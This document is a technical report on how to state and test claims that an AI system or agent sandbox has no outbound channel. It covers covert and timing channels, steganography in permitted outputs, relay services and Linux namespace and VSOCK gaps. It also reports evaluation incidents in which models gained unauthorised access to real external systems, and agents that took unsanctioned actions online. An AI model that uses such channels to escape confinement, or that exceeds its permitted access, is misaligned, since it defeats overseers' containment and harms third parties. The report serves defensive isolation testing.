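# Testing the claim that an AI system has no way to communicate outside its boundary

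## What the claim says and how information can leave a computer system

Organisations that build, test or host AI systems often state that a system runs in isolation, meaning that it has no way to send anything to the outside world. This claim matters when a system under test may write harmful code, or when a customer hands over confidential files. It is usually worded briefly, such as "the model has no internet access" or "the environment has no outbound connection", which leaves open which machines and people count as inside and what counts as sending something. In this report, the boundary is the line around the hardware, software and people that count as inside. An outbound channel is any means by which something inside can change what an observer outside sees. This definition is deliberately broad, and includes both a network cable and a delay that someone outside can time.

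### The parts of a deployment

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The file sits on an inference server, a machine that receives text, uses the weights to compute a reply, and sends it back. An agent, meaning a system that works through a task in many steps, also needs a harness, a separate program that passes text to the model and reads the reply. When the reply contains a request to run a command or edit a file, the harness has this done in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where the agent's code and tools run, and returns the result to the model. The people who read the output are users, evaluators, and staff who go through the logs.

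*Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such arrangement. Its engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the log of events into a single container, a package of processes with its own view of the machine. Code that the model wrote therefore ran beside the access tokens for other services, and a hostile instruction in a document could expose those tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. The engineers later moved the harness out of the container. It now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) splits its test framework in the same way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the framework sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, while the model runs elsewhere.

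Moving the harness out of the container also changes what a claim of isolation covers. In Anthropic's older design, the harness ran inside the container and had to call the model, so the statement "The container has no outbound connection" could hardly have been true. It could be true of the newer design, but it would cover less, because the harness and its connections are now outside the container.

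### One phrase, several boundaries

Suppose first that the boundary runs around the inference server, and that the worry is theft of the weights. The server has to send out answers, so its outbound traffic can't all be blocked. When Anthropic activated a stricter tier of security in May 2025, it therefore limited the rate at which data could leave the environments that hold the weights. The limit works because the weights are large. At one megabyte per second, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, which gives defenders time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. A hundred-character password would get out in a ten-thousandth of a second under the same limit. For the weights, then, "no outbound channel" means something like "no channel that could carry the weights away before anyone noticed". Anthropic described its controls as preliminary even for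 that purpose, and they offer almost no protection against the loss of a short secret.

Applied to a sandbox, the phrase means something else, usually that code running there has no network route to the internet. AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox separates three kinds of isolation: limits on which tools the model may use, protection of the host machine against a breakout, and control of what the sandbox can reach over the network. A statement about outbound connections normally concerns only the third, but a breakout to the host would also make it false. The network is seldom closed completely. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool for confining agent-written code on Linux, is designed on the premise that agents legitimately need to reach model providers, package registries (public collections of software) and documentation servers. In the experiment behind AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn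 about their evaluation environments?*, the researchers initially blocked all external network access except through internal proxies, programs that forwarded the agent's requests to language models. That set-up is fairly strict by current standards, but the proxies are still a path out. Text also crosses the sandbox boundary every time a tool runs, because the sandbox has to return the output to the harness to be useful.

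A wider boundary includes the model, the harness, the sandbox and the log, so traffic between them is internal and doesn't count as outside communication. The claim then concerns only the external services that the operator has connected to the agent. In Anthropic's arrangement, a dedicated proxy fetches the stored credentials and calls outside services for the model, and code in the sandbox can send changes to a remote code repository. These are outbound channels by design, and the agent is not isolated at this boundary while they are open. The statement "the sandbox cannot reach the access tokens" may still be true.

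The people who read a system's output complicate the claim that it has no outbound channel. If they are outside the boundary, each answer they read has crossed it, so the claim can hold only if it lists answers as a permitted flow, meaning an outbound channel that it allows. If they are inside, such as a small team of evaluators in a closed laboratory, the answers stay in, but information can still leave through anything the evaluators later write, upload or mention to people outside. Taken literally, the claim is therefore false of every useful system. A tester can sensibly examine whether anything leaves other than by the permitted flows, and whether those flows carry more than they should.

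### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called the service, on data that the customer wants to keep private. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the form of wrong results, but Lampson observed that a leak will generally leave no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot leak the data.

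Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner. In the crude ones, the service keeps the data in its own memory until the owner calls it, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. Others need no access to anything forbidden. The service can encode data in the amount of the bill that the owner must receive. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same files. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, in a pattern that another program on the machine can detect from changes in the machine's speed. This last signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can transmit a message reliably however small the effect, as long as it is not zero, although they make transmission slower.

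To stop these leaks, Lampson began with total isolation, a rule that a confined program must not call any other program. This rule is sufficient but impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. A looser rule lets a confined program call others if they are either trusted or confined themselves. For bills and system load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the owner may accept or refuse it. Where masking is too burdensome, the customer can settle for a limit on channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. All of these measures presuppose a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

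Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the question to AI and called it the artificial intelligence confinement problem. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, asked what happens to Lampson's fallback, limiting the channel's capacity, when the service is a capable agent. Suppose the customer can check a bill only to the nearest dollar. The cents can then take a hundred values, so each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The total leak is at most that figure times the number of bills, whoever wrote the service. Schroeder de Witt argues that we still can't assume a leak of a few bits will do little harm. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer one fragment of the data to another, but an agent that shares background knowledge with the receiver can use the whole channel to send the most damaging fact. It takes only one bit,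 for example, to reveal whether a named person has a certain diagnosis.

On this account, a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not choose what to send for its effect, the two parties lack the common knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey even that fact. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so a reviewer cannot use it to estimate how often real agents meet these conditions. It does show why a reviewer cannot dismiss a channel merely because it is slow, since a channel that may not matter when the boundary contains model weights may matter a great deal when it contains a diagnosis.

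### Five routes out

In 1973, Lampson sorted leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill for a service, and covert channels such as system load. People later began to call the misuse of storage a covert channel too, and AI deployments have added services that did not exist then. For this report, five routes are enough to describe how information can leave a system.

The outbound channel most people have in mind is an ordinary network connection, which a program uses to open a web page or send an email. Even "download only" access is an outbound channel, because the program has to send a request to fetch a page, and the request contains whatever address the program asked for.

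A relay service is one that the system is allowed to reach and that can itself reach further. A typical example is a package mirror, which keeps local copies of public software for machines without internet access and downloads any missing copies from the internet. Similarly, a name server, which translates website names into numerical addresses, forwards the queries it cannot answer. In both cases, a diagram of the sandbox alone will correctly show no route to the internet. The environment that OpenAI (2026) called highly isolated could reach only a service of this kind, and OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in that service.

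Covert channels carry messages through something that nobody meant for that purpose. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *covert storage channel* covers any system feature that lets one party signal to another by writing to a storage location that the other later reads, directly or indirectly. Two colleagues who share an online drive but aren't allowed to open each other's files have such a channel, because one can fill the drive and the other can check how much space is left. A covert timing channel carries the signal in the timing of events. According to MITRE's *Covert Timing Channel*, an entry in a public catalogue of security concepts, the sender varies some aspect of the system's behaviour over time and the receiver infers information by watching it. Someone whose internet slows down when a housemate starts a large download on the same connection has received a timing signal.

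A side channel is an unintended leak that lets an observer learn something without the system's cooperation. An outsider who watches an encrypted messaging service, for instance, cannot read the messages but can see their timing and length. A side channel may use the same physical medium as a covert channel, but a covert channel has a sender who can choose the signal, repeat it and correct errors, while the observer of a side channel can use only what happens to leak. Confinement tools often don't address side channels. The threat model of *Sandlock*, for example, excludes them along with flaws in the operating system's kernel. That limit is reasonable for such a tool, but a developer who cites the tool to support a claim of "no outbound channel" has offered no evidence about the excluded routes.

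Steganography means hiding a message inside output that looks ordinary. A simple example is a note in which the first letters of the lines spell out a word. Lampson's bill is another example, since the owner is supposed to receive it and only the exact amount is suspicious. For an AI system, the carrier might be a summary, a picture or a piece of computer code that a user asked for. A firewall doesn't help, because the output is allowed through.

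### A missing channel and an unused one

People who report on isolation often confuse the claim that no channel exists across the boundary with the claim that the model did not use one. Whether a channel exists depends on how the machines, programs and permissions fit together, regardless of which model runs inside, while whether the model used it depends on what the model did on particular occasions. Lampson made a similar point when he said that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding AI agents to commitments, likewise states isolation as an assumption about how the system is organised and does not include the agent's willingness to cooperate in that assumption.

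If the model used a channel even once, a channel exists and the claim is false. Finding that the model used none is only weak evidence for the claim, because a model with no reason to send anything will behave the same in an open environment as in a sealed one. Suppose that a channel is open and that the model would visibly use it in one run out of ten thousand. A thousand runs would then pass without incident about 90 percent of the time, compared with every time if there were no channel. A thousand runs without incident therefore raise the odds that the channel is absent by only about a tenth.

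Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that someone would notice each use. Covert channels and steganography are designed to be hard to notice, and ordinary network connections can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which the prompts said the models had no internet access, but an open path existed and nobody noticed for months. Anthropic later found that its first search of the records had missed a further set of runs with internet access, one of which contained another incident. A new model, a harder task or a different prompt can also lead to the use of a previously unused channel, even if the network stays the same. A record of good behaviour therefore applies only to the model and tasks that produced it, and a reviewer cannot treat it as a property of the boundary.

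Testing and proof are two ways to assess the claim that no channel exists. A tester tries a finite number of ways across the boundary of the actual system and reports which of them failed, so any way the tester did not think of remains untried. A proof of isolation shows that no behaviour in a mathematical description of the system lets information out. The strongest such result is noninterference, the property that nothing done inside affects what an observer sees outside. A proof covers every case, but only for the system as described, and real hardware may do things that the description omits, such as slowing down when it is busy. The guarantees in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, for example, assume that the agent is isolated. According to the paper, the usual way to satisfy this assumption is a sandbox with no network route except, where the contract permits it, one to the model provider.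 A person still has to check whether a particular sandbox meets that description.

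## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

Before checking a sandbox, a tester needs a claim about it that some possible finding would contradict. "The model has no internet access" is seldom precise enough. Suppose a tester finds that the sandbox can send queries to a public name server. The developer can answer that a name lookup isn't internet access, or that the fault affected only an older version of the sandbox. Either answer may be honest, because the claim doesn't define internet access or identify the version it covers. A testable claim specifies the boundary, the permitted flows, the possible senders and receivers, the period covered, the exact configuration, and the largest leak rate that would still count as none.

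### A claim nobody had checked

Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, supplied Anthropic with capture-the-flag exercises. In these, a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses the exercises to learn how capable a model is before release, so it runs the model without the filters that would normally block this kind of work. Its prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in the exercise had a live internet connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two firms and wrote that neither had known of the connection until late July 2026.

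Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems by basic methods, and four of those six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

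In August, while assembling records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found runs that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's account from August, gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Both figures count the runs in which a model did something harmful outside. They are not failure rates for the isolation, because the claim was false in every run that had an open path. Irregular adds that the incidents usually came after hundreds of turns, and Anthropic reports that the runs in question took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Waiting for a model to misbehave could therefore have taken a long time,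 while trying to open a public web page from one of the machines would have exposed the fault in seconds.

Anthropic's list of measures that would have surfaced the problem sooner includes careful validation of every internet access path before the evaluations started, real-time monitoring of the logs, and more thorough reading of transcripts or network logs by both firms. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. The line in the prompt did not add a second layer, because it was part of the exercise's script and did not record a check. Anthropic now asks its test partners to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. This also helps reviewers, because a sentence such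 as "You do not have internet access" in a log can be mistaken for evidence that the system had none.

Other developers had relied on the same assurance. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it of the fault on 29 July, and that OpenAI's models had also been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta was affected too. All three developers depended on one supplier's set-up, so a reviewer who heard the same claim from each of them would not have had independent confirmation of it.

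Some press reports, such as CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, described the incidents as escapes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* now carries a correction on this point. The connection was already there, and by Anthropic's account the models did not break out of anything. This matters for testing because a tester can find an open connection without any skill in attacking sandboxes.

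Irregular confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but its account is hard to check. It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic had described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also says there are "no active issues today", without saying which environments this covers or how anyone established it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He complained that it lacked dates, criteria for verifying the fixes and named owners for them.

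So far, the public's information about the cause comes from Irregular and its customers, who all have a stake in how these incidents are explained. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, may yet publish an independent account. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and lets staff share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks initially, and the two can extend it. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

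### Rewriting the sentence

Suppose a hypothetical exercise of the same general kind again starts with the claim "the model has no internet access". "The model" is the wrong subject, because the worry concerns the machines where the model's commands take effect, not the inference server. A better boundary contains the machine that runs the agent's code and the simulated company's machines that the agent attacks. The harness, the inference server, the supplier's other exercises and the internet are outside it. The claim then becomes "nothing inside the exercise can send anything out".

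The harness still has to receive the output of each command, so the claim needs an exception: "except the text output of commands, which goes to the harness, up to 100 kilobytes per command." A separate claim must cover what the harness then does with the text. If the boundary included the harness, the exception would instead be a connection to the model's API, the interface programs use to send text to a model and receive its replies. Anthropic now wants this to be the only outside connection in a cybersecurity evaluation by default, with the access keys kept outside the environment.

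Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to an evaluation, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would understate the risk. That is a fair reason to permit a flow, but the claim must then describe the flow and its purpose. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not which uses of the open internet were allowed. Some agents took unsanctioned actions involving real external services, and AISI considered the gap in the prompt a possible contributing cause.

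METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for its evaluation platform, shows permitted flows as configuration. With no settings, a sandbox can reach only the name server of its own computing cluster and the other containers in the same attempt at a task. At the strict level, a researcher who wants to allow more has to list each host by its exact name, and the platform rejects wildcards. For most listed hosts, a proxy by default allows only request types meant for fetching data. METR acknowledges that a permitted request can still carry data out, as any download request can. A claim based on this configuration could say that the sandbox contacts only the listed hosts, but not that it sends them nothing of value.

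The claim should also specify the sender and the receiver. It is easier to show that an agent won't get outside by accident than that it couldn't get out if it tried. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, its main concern was agents that damage infrastructure by accident, although it was also testing deliberate escape. Anthropic has changed its view of which kind of sender Irregular's exercises contained. In July it wrote that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. After further study, which included re-running models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic had the full records and still needed weeks to revise its view of the models' intentions, so a claim about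 the boundary should not depend on those intentions. It is more prudent to assume that the sender is trying to get a message out, with wording such as "even if the agent writes a program for the purpose."

The receivers in Irregular's exercises were real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. A covert channel usually needs a receiver that monitors more closely for a signal, and the claim must specify where such a receiver could be. A program on the same physical machine can detect timing signals that noise would hide from a receiver elsewhere on the internet. So if the supplier runs several customers' exercises on one machine, the claim should include "another program on the same host" among the possible receivers.

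The period a claim covers matters because an environment can change while its files stay the same. In one of Irregular's exercises, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular says that it normally checks for such overlaps but that its review missed this little-known site. It adds that people register new names all the time, and proposes to revalidate each evaluation before every run. Woodward objected in The Record that revalidation helps only if the overlap arose after Irregular had designed the exercise, and Irregular did not say whether it had. Revalidation is still worth doing, but it would not correct a poor initial check. For the hypothetical exercise, the claim might cover "every run from 1 to 14 March, from the moment the machines start until their deletion". A test on 1 March supports the claim for the rest of that period only if nothing relevant changes.

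The tester needs the exact configuration to know whether anything has changed. A guide on the site AI Engineer advises teams to write isolation as "enforceable claims, not a technology label", and to state the evidence that each claim requires. For the claim that no direct network traffic may leave, the evidence includes a test in which the system refuses an outbound connection. A technology label such as "it runs in a container" establishes little about isolation. According to METR's documentation, for example, its platform can run sandboxes through several providers, but its standing guarantees, such as separation between different attempts at a task, apply only to the default one. The documentation advises users of most of the others to verify isolation before relying on it. A precise claim would identify the machine image, the firewall rules and the host software by cryptographic hashes,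 short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. It would also record the settings actually in force, since defaults can override a file's settings or fill in those it leaves out.

### How small a leak counts as none

The remaining part is the leak rate. A claim of exactly zero is easy to refute but, for covert channels, nearly always false, because programs that share hardware affect one another's speed at least slightly. The claimant has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on what could leak. Suppose that at most *B* bits of a secret may leave, and that the same secret is present in *N* runs of *T* seconds each. The rate must then stay below

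*B* / (*N* × *T*) bits per second.

Suppose the exercise contains a 128-bit key and the owner can tolerate the loss of 10 bits, which would still leave an attacker 2¹¹⁸ keys to try. For a single run of 34 hours, or 122,400 seconds, the limit is about 0.00008 bits per second, or one bit every 3.4 hours. If a thousand runs use the same key and an observer can combine what leaks from each, the limit falls to one bit in about 142 days of running, which a tester would probably be unable to measure. The owner can avoid this problem by giving each run a fresh key, which brings *N* back to one.

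This arithmetic fits secrets, but it would not have captured the harm in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic observes that an exercise made up entirely of fictional material may look low-risk because nothing inside is real, yet a capable agent is a threat in itself if it can reach other people's systems. A request of a few hundred bytes may be enough to do damage, so an average rate is the wrong measure. For ordinary network traffic the threshold should be zero packets delivered to any address that the claim does not list. The tolerance of one bit every 3.4 hours applies only to covert channels. With both thresholds, the claim reads:

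> In every run of this exercise from 1 to 14 March, from the time its machines start until they are deleted, no program on those machines can deliver a network packet to any address outside the exercise except the harness. During that time, no program on them can pass information by any other means, at more than one bit every 3.4 hours, to anyone on the internet or to another program on the same host. Both limits hold even if the agent writes a program to get around them. The only permitted flow is up to 100 kilobytes of text output per command, which goes to the harness. The claim applies to the machine image, firewall rules and host software whose hashes appear in the attached list.

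The result is clumsy, but a tester can now refute it. A single packet arriving at a server the tester controls would be enough, and so would a timing signal that carries one bit an hour to a neighbouring program. A mismatch between the hashes and the running system would show that the claim no longer describes the system in use, though it would not show a leak. Trying ordinary connections from every machine may take only an afternoon, but testing the covert-channel limit requires long measurements. A developer who can't make those measurements should drop the sentence about that limit from the claim instead of leaving it untested.

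### Who answers for which part

A claim this long covers the work of several teams, often at more than one company. AISI does not assign its three axes of isolation (tooling, host and network) to particular people, but they correspond fairly well to different jobs. Whoever writes the harness decides which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Whoever operates the machines is responsible for protecting the host. AISI's toolkit offers three plug-ins that differ in how they do this: one for small groups of containers, one for larger and more complex environments, and one for high-risk evaluations, which uses virtual machines (simulated computers with stronger separation from the host). Whoever sets the routes and firewall rules is responsible for the network axis. AISI expects a senior responsible owner and the technical leads to decide case by case how much isolation an evaluation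 needs, and in its engineering playbook of June 2026 it likewise calls for its users to match containment to the risk of the work.

In the Irregular incidents, the network axis failed. The models used their tools as the exercise intended, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic has reported that a model broke through to a host machine. A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference, because the traffic left through a connection that the environment allowed. It was also unclear who was responsible for the network axis. Irregular built the environment, Anthropic wrote the prompt that described it, and the public accounts mention no one whose job was to compare the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up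 and assumptions with its customers. This would help if a named person on each side has to sign the result.

Under these axes, no team clearly owns the crossing where output returns from the sandbox to the harness. AISI has said that sandboxed agents may in future try to attack its test framework by this route and that it is considering defences. This crossing is the permitted flow in the example above, so either the harness team or the network team has to accept responsibility for it in writing.

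METR's platform has a rule for divided ownership that might have exposed the misunderstanding. At the standard level, the person who writes a task decides whether the sandbox gets internet access. At the strict level, the person who launches the evaluation decides, and if they have listed no hosts, the platform will not start a task that requests internet access. A disagreement between the two therefore blocks the run. Whether this would have stopped Irregular's exercises depends on what was wrong with them, which the public accounts do not describe. If the environment had openly requested internet access, such a rule would have caught it. If the connection came from a fault in the network itself, the request would have looked harmless, and only a test from inside the running machines would have revealed the connection.

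## Checking the configuration: network namespaces, virtual machines and routes

A reviewer can check part of an isolation claim by reading the configuration before sending any test packets. On Linux, which many agent sandboxes run on, the first thing to check is the network namespace, a feature that gives a group of processes its own network devices, routes and firewall rules. Whether running the agent in its own namespace supports the claim depends on what an administrator has since added to the namespace and what the sandbox still shares with the rest of the machine, though developers sometimes cite the namespace alone as sufficient evidence.

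### What a new namespace contains

A Linux machine starts with one set of network devices, such as a cable port or a Wi-Fi card. It also has one set of firewall rules and one table of routes, which determines the device that the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses to reach each address. A process in a new network namespace has its own version of all three. According to the Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*, the namespace also separates port numbers, both versions of the internet protocol, and the system files where Linux reports the network's state.

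Edge (2014), in *Namespaces in operation, part 7*, found only one device in a new network namespace, loopback, which lets programs on the same machine communicate over network protocols. Loopback was off, so a program inside could not contact even itself. To connect the namespace to anything, an administrator creates a pair of linked virtual devices and puts one inside. Whatever goes into one device comes out of the other, so the pair gives access only to the namespace at the other end. For internet access, the administrator must also join the outer device to a real network or set the host machine to forward the packets.

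A network namespace can therefore have anything from no connection to full use of the machine's network, so the reviewer has to check its devices and routes. A working loopback is no cause for alarm, because it belongs to the namespace alone and provides no route to the host. smcv (2024), a developer writing on the Openwall security mailing list, explained that the sandboxing tool bubblewrap switches loopback on before it gives up its privileges and starts the sandboxed program. It probably does this because ordinary programs often rely on loopback to connect to themselves.

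### What the namespace leaves shared

Network namespaces are one of the eight types of namespace in Linux, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual. Separate types cover mounted files, process numbers, user accounts and the queues that programs use to exchange messages. The time namespace covers only two clocks, and neither gives the date. No type gives a process its own kernel or processor, so programs in different namespaces can still slow each other down.

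Shared files deserve the closest look because some files on Linux are sockets, which programs use to exchange data. The Linux manual page *unix(7)* describes two kinds of named Unix socket. A pathname socket appears as a file, and a program needs write permission on that file to connect. An abstract socket has a name but no file, so file permissions don't affect it. A network namespace separates abstract sockets but not pathname sockets, which remain usable wherever the file is visible.

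In a mailing-list discussion of Fedora's *F21 System Wide Change*, a proposal to remove network access from long-running services that did not need it, one participant pointed out that such a service could still look up user accounts stored elsewhere on the network. The lookup goes through a socket file to a background program on the host, which sends the query. The participant offered this as an easy fix for services that the change would otherwise break. For a reviewer, it is an outbound channel, because a service with no network access of its own can cause network traffic and influence its contents.

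Connections that are already open are another gap. When a program opens a connection, the kernel gives it a handle, a number that identifies the connection. Programs that it starts can inherit the handle, and it can also send the handle to another running program through a Unix socket. Edge describes a design in which a parent program opens a connection and a child in an empty namespace handles the traffic. The child can use that connection but cannot open any more. In a Red Hat example with a different restriction, the settings barred a small server in a container from creating new internet sockets, but it kept working through a socket it had received at the start. An empty list of devices therefore does not rule out a live connection opened before the sandbox started.

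### Sockets between a virtual machine and its host

Before Linux 7.0, network namespaces did not isolate VSOCK sockets, which let a virtual machine and its host communicate without internet addresses or routes. Garzarella (2026), in *AF_VSOCK*, explains that all VSOCK sockets on a machine shared one global space, so programs in any namespace on the host could reach a virtual machine started inside a container. A list of network devices would not have shown this, because VSOCK devices are not standard network devices.

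Linux 7.0 introduced a "local" mode, in which these sockets can communicate only within their own namespace. The default is still the old behaviour, now called "global", so upgrading the kernel does not by itself isolate the sockets. An administrator has to select local mode before creating the namespace, and nobody can change the mode afterwards. The kernel shows the mode in a read-only setting, so this is one of the easier items to check.

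The new mode also has a limit inside virtual machines. According to Garzarella, the drivers that connect a virtual machine to its host still work only in global mode. If an agent's sandbox is a container inside a virtual machine and the container's namespace is in global mode, the agent may be able to contact the host over VSOCK, even though the container has no network device but loopback. It cannot do so in local mode. The reviewer has to check on the host whether anything there would answer.

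The current Linux kernel documentation describes a further setting, on by default, that redirects a program's attempt to contact a virtual machine the local machine does not serve. The kernel sends the attempt towards the outer host instead of refusing it. The documentation recommends turning this setting off wherever isolation depends on traffic staying between a machine and its own virtual machines. An inspection list from 2025 would have included neither setting, so a reviewer needs to know the kernel version before deciding what to inspect.

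### An inspection list

For a sandbox that should have no network traffic at all, these facts lead to the following checks on the running machine:

1. Identify the network namespace of the agent's process and of every program it starts. An empty namespace is no evidence if the agent runs in a different one.
2. List the network devices. If there is anything besides loopback, find out where the other end is.
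3. Read the route tables for IPv4 and IPv6, the two versions of the internet protocol, separately.
4. Read the firewall rules for both versions. A fresh namespace has none, which is harmless until somebody adds a device.
5. List the mounted directories and look for socket files. For each one, find out which program answers and what that program can reach.
6. List the handles that are open when the agent's first program starts, and account for every connection among them.
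7. Check whether the agent has administrator rights that would let it add a device or enter another namespace.
8. Record the kernel version, the VSOCK mode and the VSOCK fallback setting.
9. Note what else the sandbox shares with other programs, such as message queues, disks and processors, so that a tester can measure those later.

Most of these checks take minutes, but tracing the socket files can take much longer because the program behind a socket may pass requests to another program. If the claim permits some traffic, the reviewer compares each device, route and socket with the list of permitted flows and asks about any that do not match.

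### What each form of isolation relies on

A network namespace is one of several ways to keep an agent off the network. These methods differ mainly in what must work correctly to isolate the agent.

The lightest restriction is a firewall rule tied to a user account. The kernel rejects any packet sent by a process that the agent's account owns. The devices and routes remain, so the agent can get around the rule if it gains administrator rights or gets a program under another account to send something for it. Such rules often permit loopback, which here is shared by the whole machine. The agent can then talk to any local program that accepts connections there, including programs that can use the internet.

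An agent in a network namespace with no outside device has no network route out. Switching to another ordinary account doesn't create one, but an agent with full administrator rights on the machine could add a device or move to another namespace. The reviewer has to trust that the kernel keeps namespaces apart and that whoever set up the sandbox dealt with shared files and open handles.

A container combines a network namespace with several other types of namespace, usually including those for files and process numbers. This hides many socket files that a network namespace alone would leave visible, unless someone mounts them into the container. All containers on a machine still share its kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can break the isolation of them all. The container software also needs checking, because common products connect new containers to the internet by default.

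A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that gains administrator rights inside it controls that kernel but not the host's, so it cannot change firewall rules on the host. This isolation depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and on the virtual devices it provides, such as network cards and shared folders. Researchers have formally verified a few kernels and hypervisors, but most deployments use unverified ones.

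Ranking these four from weak to strong is not enough, because a stronger virtual machine does not help when the network connection itself is open, as the Irregular incidents showed. For network traffic, an ordinary process in an empty namespace would be better isolated than that virtual machine. A sensible design uses both kinds of protection, with a virtual machine around the agent and the network rules on the host, where the agent cannot edit them.

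### Five platforms in one benchmark

*RecreationWorld* (2026), a project from Alibaba, shows how much isolation can vary within a single evaluation. Its benchmark has 250 tasks, 50 on each of five platforms, and each task gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a copy. Many of the original applications are open source, so an agent with internet access could download the code. The isolation is mainly meant to protect the scores from this kind of cheating, which is a narrower aim than closing every outbound channel.

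| Platform | Network control | What the agent may still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu (Linux) | Firewall rule tied to the agent's user account | Loopback and the model's address |
| macOS | System-wide firewall that blocks by default | Loopback, a proxy for the model, name servers and the control connection |
| Windows | Firewall that blocks outbound traffic by default, with temporary exceptions | The model's address and, where needed, name servers |
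| Web | Network namespace without routes | The model and a local copy of the website, through Unix sockets |
| Android | No verified packet filter | Not established |

The Ubuntu design has the same weakness as any rule tied to an account, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee would not cover an agent that gained higher privileges. In one recorded run on Ubuntu, nothing left the machine, but the separate accounts did not hide programs from each other. File permissions stopped the agent from reading the original program, so it looked at the list of running processes and worked out which web engine the program used.

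The Web design deliberately uses pathname sockets. The namespace has no route, but two relays connect it through Unix sockets to the model and to the local website. These relays are absent while the agent's code is being built into a finished site. A reviewer who inspected only the routes would find none and miss both permitted flows.

On Windows, the software confirms before each run that the firewall settings are in force and that the agent can reach the model. It also confirms that a forbidden address is blocked, but only "when a reachable negative-control endpoint is available". Without such an address, the researchers have evidence that the rules exist but not that they blocked anything. The Web version tries public internet addresses directly. On both platforms, a failed check aborts the run, so the researchers lose a result instead of unknowingly continuing with weaker isolation.

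Android is the exception. The agent's Android environment contains no storage or model secrets, the build uses software libraries prepared in advance, and some of the original applications don't request internet permission. According to the paper, the current release does not verify a packet filter, and these measures "do not establish hard network isolation". This does not show that an agent on Android reached the internet, but a claim that the whole benchmark runs without internet access would be unsupported for a fifth of the tasks.

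### Asking a solver whether a packet can get through

One person can inspect a single sandbox by hand, but a cloud network may have thousands of machines and far more rules. A route to the internet may depend on a combination of settings that each look harmless alone. Automated reachability analysis handles this by translating the configuration into logic. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) describes Tiros, a tool that does this for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

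Tiros combines a specification, a snapshot and a query into a single formula. The specification describes how AWS components behave in general, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot lists the machines, routes and firewall settings in one network at one moment. The query is the question, for example whether anything can get from machine A to the internet. Tiros answers it without sending any packets, by passing the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

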